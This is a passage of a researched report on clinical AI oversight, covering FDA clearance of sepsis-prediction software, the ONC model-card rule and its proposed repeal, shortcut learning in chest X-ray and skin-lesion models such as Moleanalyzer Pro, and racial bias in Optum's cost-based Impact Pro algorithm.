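The FDA authorised its first sepsis-prediction tool, Sepsis ImmunoScore, on 2 April 2024. Its maker, the Chicago company Prenosis, used the "de novo" route, which is for new types of device with no approved predecessor. The software combines 22 measurements into a score for the risk of sepsis within 24 hours, and Prenosis tested it on about 750 people at three sites, according to MedTech Dive.

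ImmunoScore has a narrower use than Epic's model. It makes one prediction, and only for patients whose doctor already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture. It can help the doctor judge how worried to be, but it can't detect sepsis that nobody suspects.

Bayesian Health, a company founded by the Johns Hopkins researcher Suchi Saria, makes a closer competitor. Its software monitors every adult in the emergency department or on the wards and flags those at high risk of sepsis. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) records that the agency received the application on 6 March 2025 and cleared the software on 30 April 2026. The company used the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, in this case ImmunoScore.

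Innolitics' *K250680* (2026) reproduces the evidence from Bayesian's test of the software on 7,732 hospital encounters at four hospitals. Doctors reviewed the possible cases to decide which patients had sepsis, a better standard than the billing codes Epic had used. The software flagged 185 of the 233 septic patients, a sensitivity of 79.4%. It also flagged 784 of the 7,499 others, so roughly one in five flagged patients had sepsis. Of the 1,895 individual flags, 11.7% were correct.

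Bayesian missed one of its own targets, which was to show sensitivity above 80% even at the low end of the margin of error. The low end was 74.2%. The FDA cleared the product anyway on the "totality" of its performance, reasoning that sepsis is rarer among all patients than among those already suspected of having it. That explains why a smaller share of the product's flags were correct, but not why it missed the sensitivity target.

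The test was also more forgiving about timing than the Michigan study of Epic's model. A flag counted as correct if it appeared up to 24 hours before or after sepsis began, so some of the 185 may have come too late to warn anyone. The software's inputs include medications and consultation orders, but the published summary has no analysis limited to flags that came before doctors acted, the check that revealed the weakness of Epic's first version. Clearance did come with a plan to monitor the software's performance after sale and investigate any decline. Epic's customers had to arrange both themselves.

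Both companies had commercial reasons to seek review. Saria said in 2022 that a bigger role for the FDA "actually only helps Bayesian's case", because weak products were making it harder to sell good ones. Clearance could also make hospitals that use the software eligible for extra Medicare payments from October 2026, according to Medical Device Network (2026).

### Disclosure by record vendors

The other federal rule came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC), which certifies health-record software. Certification is voluntary, but vendors want it because it lets their software qualify for incentives in federal programmes. In December 2023 the office added a condition for prediction models supplied with certified software. It requires vendors to tell customers how a model should be used, its known risks and how they maintain it, Healthcare Dive reported. The Regulatory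 Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) counts 31 required facts, including how the developer built and validated the tool. The requirement took effect at the start of 2025.

The office calls this disclosure a "model card", and the California Attorney General (2026) compared it to a nutrition label. The rule does not require a model to be accurate. But a hospital could have learned from a card that Epic had trained its first sepsis model to predict billing codes, or that the model's inputs included antibiotic orders. A buyer could then have raised the same questions in 2017 that Singh and his colleagues raised in 2021. Outside researchers benefit less, because vendors only have to show the information to a limited set of users.

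The office proposed to abolish the requirement after it had been in force for about a year. The proposal, HTI-5, would remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven. One revision would "fully remove" the model card, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. That change would apply as soon as a final rule took effect, while some other removals would not apply until January 2027.

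The office proposed removing the cards because their clinical usefulness had not been demonstrated and because White House policy is to deregulate AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The first would be a good reason if hospitals had tried the cards for several years and ignored them, but one year is a short time to show a clinical benefit from paperwork that mainly helps buyers choose. California's attorney general wrote in February 2026 to oppose the removal. HTI-5 was still a proposal in August.

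### How much the published findings contributed

The FDA would almost certainly have issued some guidance without the Michigan study. Congress had changed the law in 2016, and the agency had published two drafts before the study appeared in June 2021. The agency cited only one research paper in the 2022 guidance, a 2004 article on automation bias. According to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA Issues Final Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance* (2022), the agency based its updated examples on software it had reviewed over the previous three years.

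The study could still have influenced how strict the final version was. Thompson noted that the FDA's argument that doctors would trust software too much was new since the 2019 draft, and the Michigan results came out in between. But the argument doesn't match the finding very well, because Singh and his colleagues had shown that a model was inaccurate, and the FDA's concern would apply to an accurate sepsis alarm too. I suspect that the study made a strict reading easier to defend, and that the FDA would have classified sepsis alarms as devices anyway.

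The study probably had little to do with the decisions to seek clearance. Prenosis applied in May 2023, seven months after the guidance, but its chief executive says the company chose that path before the FDA required it. Prenosis had been working towards clearance with Roche Diagnostics since 2020. Saria says Bayesian also spent years working with the FDA, according to MedCity News (2026).

Published findings are more likely to have influenced the disclosure rule. It required companies that supply prediction models inside health records to disclose the kind of information whose absence had let Epic's first model spread unexamined. California's attorney general describes the rule as a response to the rapid spread of automated tools trained on health records, a broader concern than one bad sepsis model. Published failures, including Epic's and the biased health-cost algorithm covered later,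 were probably part of the case for acting on that concern. If so, this is the federal rule that outside research influenced most. It is also the one the government has proposed to repeal.

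## Medical imaging models that rely on shortcuts

Epic's first sepsis model partly detected doctors' own suspicions, and models that read medical images can go wrong in a similar way. An X-ray or a skin photograph often contains traces of what doctors have already noticed or done, and a model can score well by detecting those traces instead of the disease. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it correlates with the right answer in the training data but is not what the model should detect.

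Most published evidence on shortcuts comes from models that researchers trained themselves and that no hospital used, so there was no product to fix. The clearest case in a commercial product is Moleanalyzer Pro, a German program that helps dermatologists assess moles.

### How a model learns to detect the chest drain

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, happens when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. It can appear on an X-ray as a faint line where the edge of the lung has pulled away. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, into that space to let the air out, and the tube is easy to see on later X-rays.

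A model that should find pneumothoraces can end up finding drains instead:

1. Developers collect X-rays from a hospital's archive and label each one by whether the radiologist's report mentions a pneumothorax.
2. Many of the patients with a pneumothorax were already under treatment when they had the X-ray, so their images show a drain.
3. During training, the model gives each image a probability of pneumothorax. The training program compares it with the label and adjusts the model to reduce the error.
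4. Detecting drains reduces the error a lot, and a drain is easier to detect than the faint edge of a lung. The labels contain nothing that would steer the model away from it.
5. The developers test the model on other X-rays from the same archive. Drains go with pneumothoraces there too, so the results look excellent.

The model then does worst on the patients who need it most. Someone whose pneumothorax nobody has noticed yet doesn't have a drain.

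Drains and disease often appear together in real data. In one of the most widely used public X-ray collections, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 1,692 of the 2,665 test X-rays labelled with a pneumothorax show a drain, according to *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026).

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, measured how much a model can come to rely on the drain. They trained a model on X-rays in which a drain appeared in 75% of the images with a pneumothorax and 25% of those without. When they tested it on images where every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain and nobody else did, the AUROC was 0.995. When they reversed the pattern, the AUROC fell to 0.23, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the model usually rated healthy lungs with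 a drain as more likely to be collapsed than collapsed lungs without one. A model that detected only drains would have scored 1.0 and 0.0. The test used only 100 images, but ten repeat runs gave very similar results.

### Pneumonia, COVID-19 and hidden subgroups

A model can also use signs of where an image came from as a shortcut. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), John Zech and colleagues used about 158,000 X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. About a third of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the other two sources. A model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together had an AUROC of 0.93 on new images from those sources but only 0.82 on images from Indiana.

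The researchers found that a network could tell which hospital an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. They also calculated that a model that used only the hospital and ignored the lungs would have an AUROC of 0.86 on the combined NIH and Mount Sinai images. A developer who saw an AUROC of 0.93 might therefore think the model had learned far more about pneumonia than it had. The drop in Indiana could also have other causes, such as differences in how radiologists word their reports, and some of the study's other comparisons between hospitals found no significant drop. These were research models that no hospital was using on patients.

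The problem was extreme in models for detecting COVID-19. In 2020 many researchers, in a hurry, took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of everyone else from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the disease. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models on data like this to see what they would learn. The AUROC was close to 1.0 on new images from the same collections but below 0.8 on images from elsewhere. The models relied partly on text markers near the edge of the image and on the position of the patient's shoulders. These too were research models, built to resemble ones other scientists had published.

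In *Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures in machine learning for medical imaging* (2020), Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined how a good average result can conceal a group of patients for whom a model works badly. They trained a research model on the NIH collection to detect pneumothorax. Pedersen and colleagues give its AUROC as 0.940 on images with chest drains and 0.770 on images without. The collection's original labels did not include drains, so testing with those labels alone would have given one reassuring figure. The researchers had to add drain labels to see the gap.

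These results don't prove that commercial products have the same flaws. Companies may use better data, and some have surely read the papers. But a model trained on hospital archives could learn the same shortcuts, and outsiders can rarely check, because they need access to the product and images with the right extra labels.

### Moleanalyzer Pro, surgical ink and scale bars

Outsiders were able to check Moleanalyzer Pro. FotoFinder, a Bavarian company, sells it to dermatologists for use with dermoscopic images, magnified pictures of the skin. A neural network trained on more than 150,000 images scores each mole or other spot from 0 to 1 for similarity to skin cancer. FotoFinder advises doctors to pay close attention to any spot that scores 0.5 or more.

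Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with a violet surgical pen before they photograph it or cut it out. Dermatologists at the University of Heidelberg and elsewhere suspected that this ink might affect an imaging model's score. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), they compared images of 130 moles with and without ink, and also cropped the inked images to remove the marks. In 2021, Winkler, Sies and colleagues, largely the same group, did a similar test with scale bars, the small rulers that some cameras add to a picture. They digitally added six manufacturers' scale bars to each of 130 images. Both sets had 23 melanomas, the most dangerous common skin cancer, and 107 harmless moles.

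| Images | Melanomas flagged, of 23 | Harmless moles wrongly flagged, of 107 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Ink, cropped out | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |
| No scale bar | 20 | 13 | 0.953 |
| Scale bar with the most false alarms | 20 to 22 | 107 | not reported separately |

Ink more than tripled the number of false alarms. Four of the six scale bars also raised the number sharply, to between 60 and 107, and with the worst one the program flagged every harmless mole. Neither ink nor scale bars made the program miss more melanomas, but the tests included only 23 melanomas, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

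The ink is probably there because doctors mark the moles that worry them. If so, melanomas in the training images would have had ink beside them more often than harmless moles did. The same could be true of scale bars, since doctors have more reason to measure a suspicious mole.

A hospital that checked only the AUROC could have missed most of the problem, because the AUROC fell much less than the false alarms rose. With ink, it stayed above 0.92 while the number of false alarms went from 17 to 58. Only two of the four harmful scale bars lowered the AUROC significantly. The marks raised the scores of harmless moles and melanomas alike, which left the ranking largely intact but pushed many harmless moles over the threshold.

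The main risk to patients is an unnecessary operation. A dermatologist who can see the ink may well discount a high score. Taking the photograph before marking the skin avoids the problem. Winkler and colleagues recommended leaving scale bars out of images meant for the software unless someone takes specific steps to counteract their effect.

### What FotoFinder did

FotoFinder has told doctors to avoid some of the conditions that cause the errors. In its manual for version 6.1, FotoFinder (2024) tells them not to use the score within 30 mm of "contaminations or markings (e.g. tattoos)", which seems to include surgical ink. The company also lists requesting a score on an image with a visible tattoo as a foreseeable misuse. It is unclear whether FotoFinder added the rule in response to the 2019 study or already had it.

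The same list of restrictions does not mention scale bars. FotoFinder sells a lens that puts a scale in the picture, and the manual explains how to calibrate the image for measurements with it. The manual also tells doctors, without giving a reason, to treat the score "with reservations" when they have calibrated an image by hand. The concern may be about magnification rather than the scale itself.

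FotoFinder has also added a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that contributed most to the score. The company presents the map as a new feature in an undated announcement, *Harmless naevus or dangerous melanoma?*. According to the product page, *Moleanalyzer pro*, the map helps a doctor understand "whether artifacts may have influenced" the result. It could help a doctor notice that the program had reacted to ink, but only if the doctor opens the map and interprets it correctly. The map is available only in the online version.

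There appears to be no public record of FotoFinder retraining the network to ignore ink or scale bars, or commenting on either study. The company does know about the scale-bar study, which it includes in a list of scientific studies on its website, but the list omits the ink study. FotoFinder also says there that it can continuously update its algorithms, so it may have fixed the problem without announcing it. If so, customers using the online version would have the fix, but those running the network on their own computers might not.

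Nobody seems to have repeated the ink or scale-bar tests on a later version, so it is unknown whether ink still triples the program's false alarms. Repeating them would take little work, since the original tests needed only 130 moles. The Heidelberg dermatologists did test the product again, but for its response to changes in zoom and rotation. For *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues took 2,744 images of 385 skin lesions. The AUROC was 0.947 and the scores were mostly stable, although about one repeat image in 13 moved a lesion across the threshold. The program therefore handles ordinary variation between photographs fairly well.

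The tested product was legally on sale in Europe, but that did not mean a regulator had checked it for this kind of error. NICE, the body that advises Britain's National Health Service on treatments and technology, recorded version 3.4 as a Class I device, the lowest risk class, in which manufacturers generally certify their own products. Britain's medicines regulator had not reported any safety issues with the product, but thought it should be in Class IIa because a missed diagnosis poses a moderate risk. Zimmermann and colleagues say the program they tested was certified in Class IIa, which requires an outside body to assess it. The change appears to have come from stricter classification rules, and there is no sign that the ink or scale-bar studies caused it.

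In terms of the five stages, FotoFinder has restricted how doctors should use the product and given them a way to notice some errors. Doctors who follow the instructions are probably less affected by the ink problem. The software itself may or may not have changed. FotoFinder also tells doctors not to use the score on people with darker skin (Fitzpatrick type IV and above), because it has trained and assessed the network only on lighter skin.

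### Ways to remove a shortcut

Researchers have developed several ways to make a model rely less on a shortcut. The simplest is to rebalance the training data. If few images show a pneumothorax without a drain, developers can use those images more often during training, until the drain no longer predicts the disease.

Another method, feature disentanglement, trains the model to store information about the disease separately from information about the shortcut. A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers before it makes a prediction. Developers can split this list in two, train one part to predict the disease and the other to predict the shortcut, and penalise the network when the two parts contain overlapping information. The disease prediction then has to come from numbers that contain little information about the shortcut. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement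 in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared several versions of this method on handwritten digits, chest X-rays and eye scans. Combining disentanglement with rebalanced data gave the best results.

Kina and Petersen's method corrects the network's scores without changing the network. Suppose that 75% of the training images with a drain show a pneumothorax, compared with 25% of those without. The model will learn to give higher scores to patients with a drain. If two patients both score 50% and only one has a drain, the lungs of the patient without a drain must look considerably more suspicious.

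The correction divides each patient's odds of pneumothorax by the odds in that patient's group. If one patient with a drain and one without both score 50%, each has odds of 1 to 1. The odds in the group with drains are 3 to 1, so the first patient's corrected odds are 1 to 3, or 25%. The odds in the group without drains are 1 to 3, so the second patient's corrected odds are 3 to 1, or 75%.

A correction based on this idea raised the AUROC on the reversed images from 0.23 to 0.73. It lowered the AUROC on the easy images from 0.995 to 0.73, because the drain no longer helped. The improvement on the reversed images suggests that the network had learned something about lungs, but that the drain had more influence on its predictions. If that holds for other models, a vendor could sometimes repair a product without retraining the whole network. However, the correction would require information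 on whether each new patient has a drain, and an AUROC of 0.73 is not especially good.

All of these methods require someone to identify the shortcut first. For example, developers can rebalance for drains only if they have thought of drains and labelled them. Published findings are therefore useful even when they concern research models, because they give developers a list of features to check.

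### Shortcuts in newer general-purpose models

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images and often on the accompanying reports, and adapt it to a particular task. Recent studies suggest that these models still rely on shortcuts such as drains and markers, despite their broader training.

Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, tested four chest X-ray models, two of them foundation models. They used an image generator to add a single disease to a normal X-ray, leaving the rest of the picture mostly unchanged. In all four models, this also changed the predictions for other diseases. Adding a lung mass made Ark+, the foundation model least prone to shortcuts, raise its predictions for every other disease by 20 to 58 percentile points. The models seem to have learned that patients with one disease often have others.

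Some of that effect may be legitimate. When radiologists checked the edited images, they found that for most of the added diseases, the generator had also enlarged the heart in 35% to 50% of cases, so a model that reported an enlarged heart in those cases was right. But this can't explain why adding fluid to the lungs also made models more likely to report a hernia. Training a new model on a mixture of real and edited images removed most of the effect and improved accuracy on five of six diseases at outside hospitals. It also introduced a milder error in the opposite direction, in which the new model tended to underestimate a second disease when one was already present, because each edited image had only one added disease.

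The evidence on drains is more mixed. Pedersen and colleagues tested MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical text, by adding a simple classifier. It detected pneumothorax with an AUROC of 0.840 in patients with drains and 0.812 in those without, a far smaller gap than in Oakden-Rayner's 2020 model. The researchers saw other signs of a shortcut in how the model's confidence changed from layer to layer, but their drain labels were unreliable. Three of the five images they inspected by eye showed a drain despite being labelled as having none. They also cite earlier work in which six models of this type all did better on X-rays with drains.

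Kina and Petersen built pneumothorax detectors on two other foundation models, MedImageInsight and MedSigLIP. They found that the MedImageInsight detector was overconfident for patients with drains and underconfident for those without. Because they had deliberately trained it on data with a strong shortcut, the result is evidence that using a foundation model doesn't prevent the problem, but it doesn't show that any particular hospital has it. A general-purpose network probably records the drain along with the rest of the image, and a classifier added to it will use the drain if doing so helps it predict the diagnosis.

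These studies found that the shortcuts described in 2018 to 2020 can reappear in models built years later by teams that could have read the earlier work. None of the studies tested a finished diagnostic product.

### The FDA's draft guidance and the evidence behind cleared devices

Software that analyses medical images never qualified for the Cures Act exemption, so its makers need FDA authorisation in the United States. The agency can therefore ask about shortcuts before a product goes on sale. The FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) proposes that companies describe how they collected and managed their data, how they developed and validated the model, and how they will monitor its performance after sale. Companies would also submit evidence on whether the device works similarly well for people of different races, ethnicities, sexes and ages.

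Comparing results by sex or race could have revealed the errors that Gender Shades reported, but it would probably miss a model's reliance on chest drains, since patients of every group have them. To find that shortcut, a company would have to compare results for patients with and without drains. Testing at several hospitals is a better safeguard against errors like those in Zech's models, provided that at least one of the hospitals did not supply training data.

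The document was still a draft in late 2025, marked as not for implementation. Like the agency's other guidance, a final version would not be binding.

The public record suggests that many companies have supplied little evidence that would expose a shortcut. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the FDA's public summaries for 691 devices. Only 127 gave the number of places where the company had tested the device, so a buyer can't tell from the rest whether it was tested at one hospital or twenty. Only 60 of the 691 summaries reported any check for bias.

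Estimates of how many devices have clinical evidence vary with the definition:

| Study | Devices | Evidence counted | Devices with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | clinical performance study | 505 (56%) |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | 717, all in radiology | clinical testing | 208 (29%) |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | 717, all in radiology | prospective testing | 33 (5%) |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 | registered clinical trial | 34 (2.5%) |
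| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 | effect on patients' health | 3 (0.2%) |

The figures come from Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*; Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*; and Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Prospective testing, in which researchers plan the test before enrolling new patients, is especially useful here because it makes it easier to include people whom doctors have not yet diagnosed or treated, and whose images therefore lack the telltale drain.

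The lowest figures are a harsh standard for some products, because a program that measures organ volume may not need a trial that counts deaths. Companies may also have given the FDA evidence that the agency did not publish, but hospitals can't use unpublished evidence when deciding what to buy, nor can outsiders when deciding what to test.

### Recalls of AI devices

If regulators or companies were acting on published shortcut findings, some of that action might show up as recalls. In the United States, a recall can mean either removing a device or correcting it where it is. Ren and colleagues found that 43 of 903 AI devices, or 4.8%, had been recalled by August 2024, half of them within about 15 months of authorisation. Lin and colleagues counted 40 recalled devices out of 691, and Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled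 Medical Devices*, counted 60 out of 950. The studies covered different sets of devices and matched them to recall records in different ways.

None of the three traces a recall to a published shortcut finding. Lin and colleagues give one example reason for each device's recall, and most are ordinary engineering faults, such as a low battery, images flipped left to right or a scan attached to the wrong patient. The closest to a diagnostic flaw is one program's low sensitivity, for which they give no cause. Ren and colleagues found that the most frequently reported problems with recalled devices concerned how people used them, followed by faults in the software's operation and in its output.

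A shortcut could still go unidentified in these records. Of the 182 recall events Lee and colleagues counted, 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors, a category broad enough to include errors from a model that depends on drains. The codes Ren and colleagues used are just as broad. A company that discovered such a flaw could also retrain the model and release an ordinary update, which Lee and colleagues would not have counted unless the company had labelled it a recall.

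Shortcuts are also unlikely to trigger a recall in the usual way, through a report that a device has malfunctioned. A doctor who finds a pneumothorax that the software missed sees one mistake, and every diagnostic tool makes some. The pattern appears only when someone collects many such cases and sorts them by whether the patient had a chest drain.

Devices without published clinical studies seem to be recalled more often. In Ren and colleagues' data, companies recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for the type of company, the year and the medical specialty. Better testing before sale may catch faults that would otherwise lead to a recall, or companies that test more may also be more careful in other ways. Neither study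 can show whether the extra testing would have caught a shortcut, because even a test on images from the same archive as the training data would count as validation.

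## The algorithm that used health costs to measure health needs

A model can go wrong because its developers trained it to predict the wrong quantity. The best-known example is a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. In 2019 researchers reported that it favoured white patients over Black patients who were sicker. The company that sold it confirmed the result on its own data and helped test a remedy that removed most of the bias. However, there appears to be no public evidence that customers received the improved version.

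The program, Impact Pro, came from Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group, which also owns the largest American health insurer. Hospitals used it to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals want to offer them to the patients who will benefit most. By industry estimates, software of this type scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

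### Predicting cost in place of need

No database records how much care a person will need next year, so developers trained their models to predict cost, which insurance records contain and which is usually higher for sick people. Cost was a proxy label for need, just as Epic used billing codes as a proxy for sepsis and criminal justice models use arrests as a proxy for crimes.

Suppose two patients are equally ill with diabetes, high blood pressure, heart failure and kidney disease. One lives near a clinic, sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year. The other can't easily get time off work, misses appointments and costs $7,000. A program that predicts costs perfectly will rank the first patient far above the second. If the hospital offers a nurse to everyone with a predicted cost above $10,000, the second patient won't get one until they are sick enough to need over $3,000 more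 treatment a year. Checking the predictions against actual costs would not reveal the problem, because both predictions were right.

If Black patients are more often in the second patient's position, the program will favour white patients even if its inputs exclude race, as Impact Pro's did.

### What the study found

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital was one of Optum's customers. The researchers had the program's inputs and scores and knew what it was trained to predict, information that outsiders rarely have about a commercial product. They could also compare the scores with the patients' medical records.

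The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than white patients with the same score. These measurements matter because the number of diagnoses depends partly on how often someone sees a doctor, so that number alone could understate how ill Black patients were.

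There was almost no gap in costs. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less surgery and fewer specialist appointments, but more emergency care and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including poor transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of doctors, and discrimination.

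The researchers estimated how the bias affected selection by simulating the replacement of healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real program would probably achieve a smaller increase, because the simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have that year, which nobody knows in advance.

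A second experiment gives a more realistic estimate. The researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicted | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
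| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the selected group. The group also accounted for less of the hospital's future spending, which matters to a hospital whose contracts make it bear part of the cost of care. That is the best argument for the cost label, but not a very good one, because care management saves money mainly by preventing emergencies and increases spending on things like primary care. A hospital that cared only about its budget would therefore do better to predict avoidable cost, which would also lead it to select more Black patients.

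### A repair tested with the vendor

The researchers had no contact with Optum until they finished their analysis. The company then repeated the analysis on national data covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Optum's replication is strong evidence that the problem was not limited to one hospital. Amazon, by contrast, had said it could not reproduce the re-audit of Rekognition.

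Obermeyer's team and Optum then tried replacing the algorithm's label, future cost, with an index that combined cost and health. They kept the data, the inputs and the training process the same. The 48,772 excess conditions fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The index still included cost, so it was a compromise that a cost-conscious customer might accept.

The 84% reduction was in a trial version and applies to only one measure of bias. The gaps in blood pressure or kidney function might have shrunk by less. The researchers kept working with Optum without pay, aiming to include the improvements in a future round of development.

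### Optum's public statements

Optum was less accepting in public, where it said it appreciated the researchers' work but called their conclusion "misleading", according to the AI Incident Database's copy of a 2019 report in *Nature*. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) quotes UnitedHealth as saying the cost model "was highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." Optum spokesman Tyler Mason said such tools need continual review and should never replace a doctor's knowledge of the patient, according to PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*.

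By 2020 Mason was blaming the hospital. He told the magazine Undark that the study "grossly mischaracterized" the program based on "one health system's incorrect use of it", according to Massive Science's *Is artificial intelligence worsening COVID-19's toll on Black Americans?*

Optum was right that the program predicted cost equally well for both groups, and Obermeyer agreed. Its claim that one hospital had misused the program is much harder to believe. Obermeyer replied that everyone knew the program predicted cost and "everyone was very obviously using it to predict risk". *How software infuses racism into U.S. health care* (Ross, 2020), a STAT investigation, found that the makers of the most widely used programs advertised them as a way to direct resources to the neediest patients, and that none warned users about racial disparities.

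The study also tested the defence that doctors, who make the final decision, can correct the algorithm's bias. Doctors at the hospital considered patients with scores in roughly the top half and could recommend them for the programme. Of the patients who joined, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, so the doctors corrected very little of the bias. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions from each band of scores would have given 26.9%. A hospital with its own analysts could have made that change without waiting for Optum.

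### What happened to the product

Obermeyer told the US Senate Finance Committee in February 2024 that he and Optum's technical staff had rebuilt the algorithm and made it much less biased, but that it was "not totally clear" whether the company was selling the new version or the original (Senate Finance Committee, *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care*, hearing record published 2026). He would probably have known more than most outsiders about a release, so his uncertainty suggests that Optum may not have released the new version, though it could have done so without telling him.

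He was firmer about the industry as a whole. In his written testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) said that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today". He explained at the hearing that none of the companies had publicly disavowed cost predictors and that he had seen no evidence that these had been withdrawn. His conclusion therefore rests partly on a lack of evidence to the contrary. The committee's chairman, Ron Wyden, suggested that about 100 million patients were still affected, but he had no count to rely on and had roughly reduced Obermeyer's 2019 estimate of 150 million.

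In terms of the five stages, Optum confirmed the finding and helped develop a change, but there is no public sign that it put the change into the product, that hospitals installed it or that outsiders tested it. The closest thing to a re-audit, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025), used 1,024 patient records to test whether a new method could detect the biased cost label and help choose a better one, but it did not test the software Optum now sells.

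Ross counted at least half a dozen other common programs that predicted costs in a similar way, so other companies had reason to check their products. One competitor, the actuarial firm Milliman (2020), applied the study's definition of bias to two of its models for Medicare patients and reported no sign of bias. The test was not independent, but it suggests that publication led at least one other firm to check its models. Obermeyer's team also offered free audits to the insurers, health systems and developers that approached it, so some of them may have fixed problems without announcing it.

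### Inquiries by New York and the Senate

New York's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive on 25 October 2019, the day the study was published. They told the company to show that Impact Pro was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. They called the discriminatory results "unlawful in New York", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. No regulator made as strong a demand of Epic over its sepsis model. The state does not appear to have published a result.

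The inquiry may even have discouraged a public fix. A company that says its product works as designed would find it awkward to announce a less biased version while regulators are asking whether the old one was illegal. That could help explain why Optum cooperated with the researchers in private but criticised their study in public, though the company has not given this reason.

Wyden and another Democratic senator, Cory Booker, also wrote to five large health companies (UnitedHealth, Blue Cross Blue Shield, Cigna, Humana and Aetna) to ask what algorithms they used and how they guarded against bias, according to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*. They sent further questions to the Federal Trade Commission and the agency that runs Medicare. The deadline for replies was 31 December 2019, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Senators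 seek answers from CMS, private payers on potential racial bias*.

Obermeyer told the committee that the letters had "a great impact", but he was speaking to one of the senators who wrote them, and he gave no example of a product that had changed. The letters could request information but couldn't force anyone to fix an algorithm. Earlier in 2019, Wyden and Booker had introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have required companies to fix discriminatory algorithms. Wyden was still arguing for such a law at the 2024 hearing.

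### The federal rule on decision tools

In May 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a binding rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. Section 1557 already banned discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. One section of the rule (Federal Register, 2024) applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". According to a law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, these tools include paper flowcharts as well as software, and the covered uses include deciding who is eligible for certain care. Choosing patients for a care management programme seems to be covered.

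Hospitals and insurers must make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure a protected trait, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. Impact Pro did not use race, but it used age and sex, so it would have been one of the tools a hospital had to look for. A cost predictor with no such inputs could fall outside this requirement, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply to its use.

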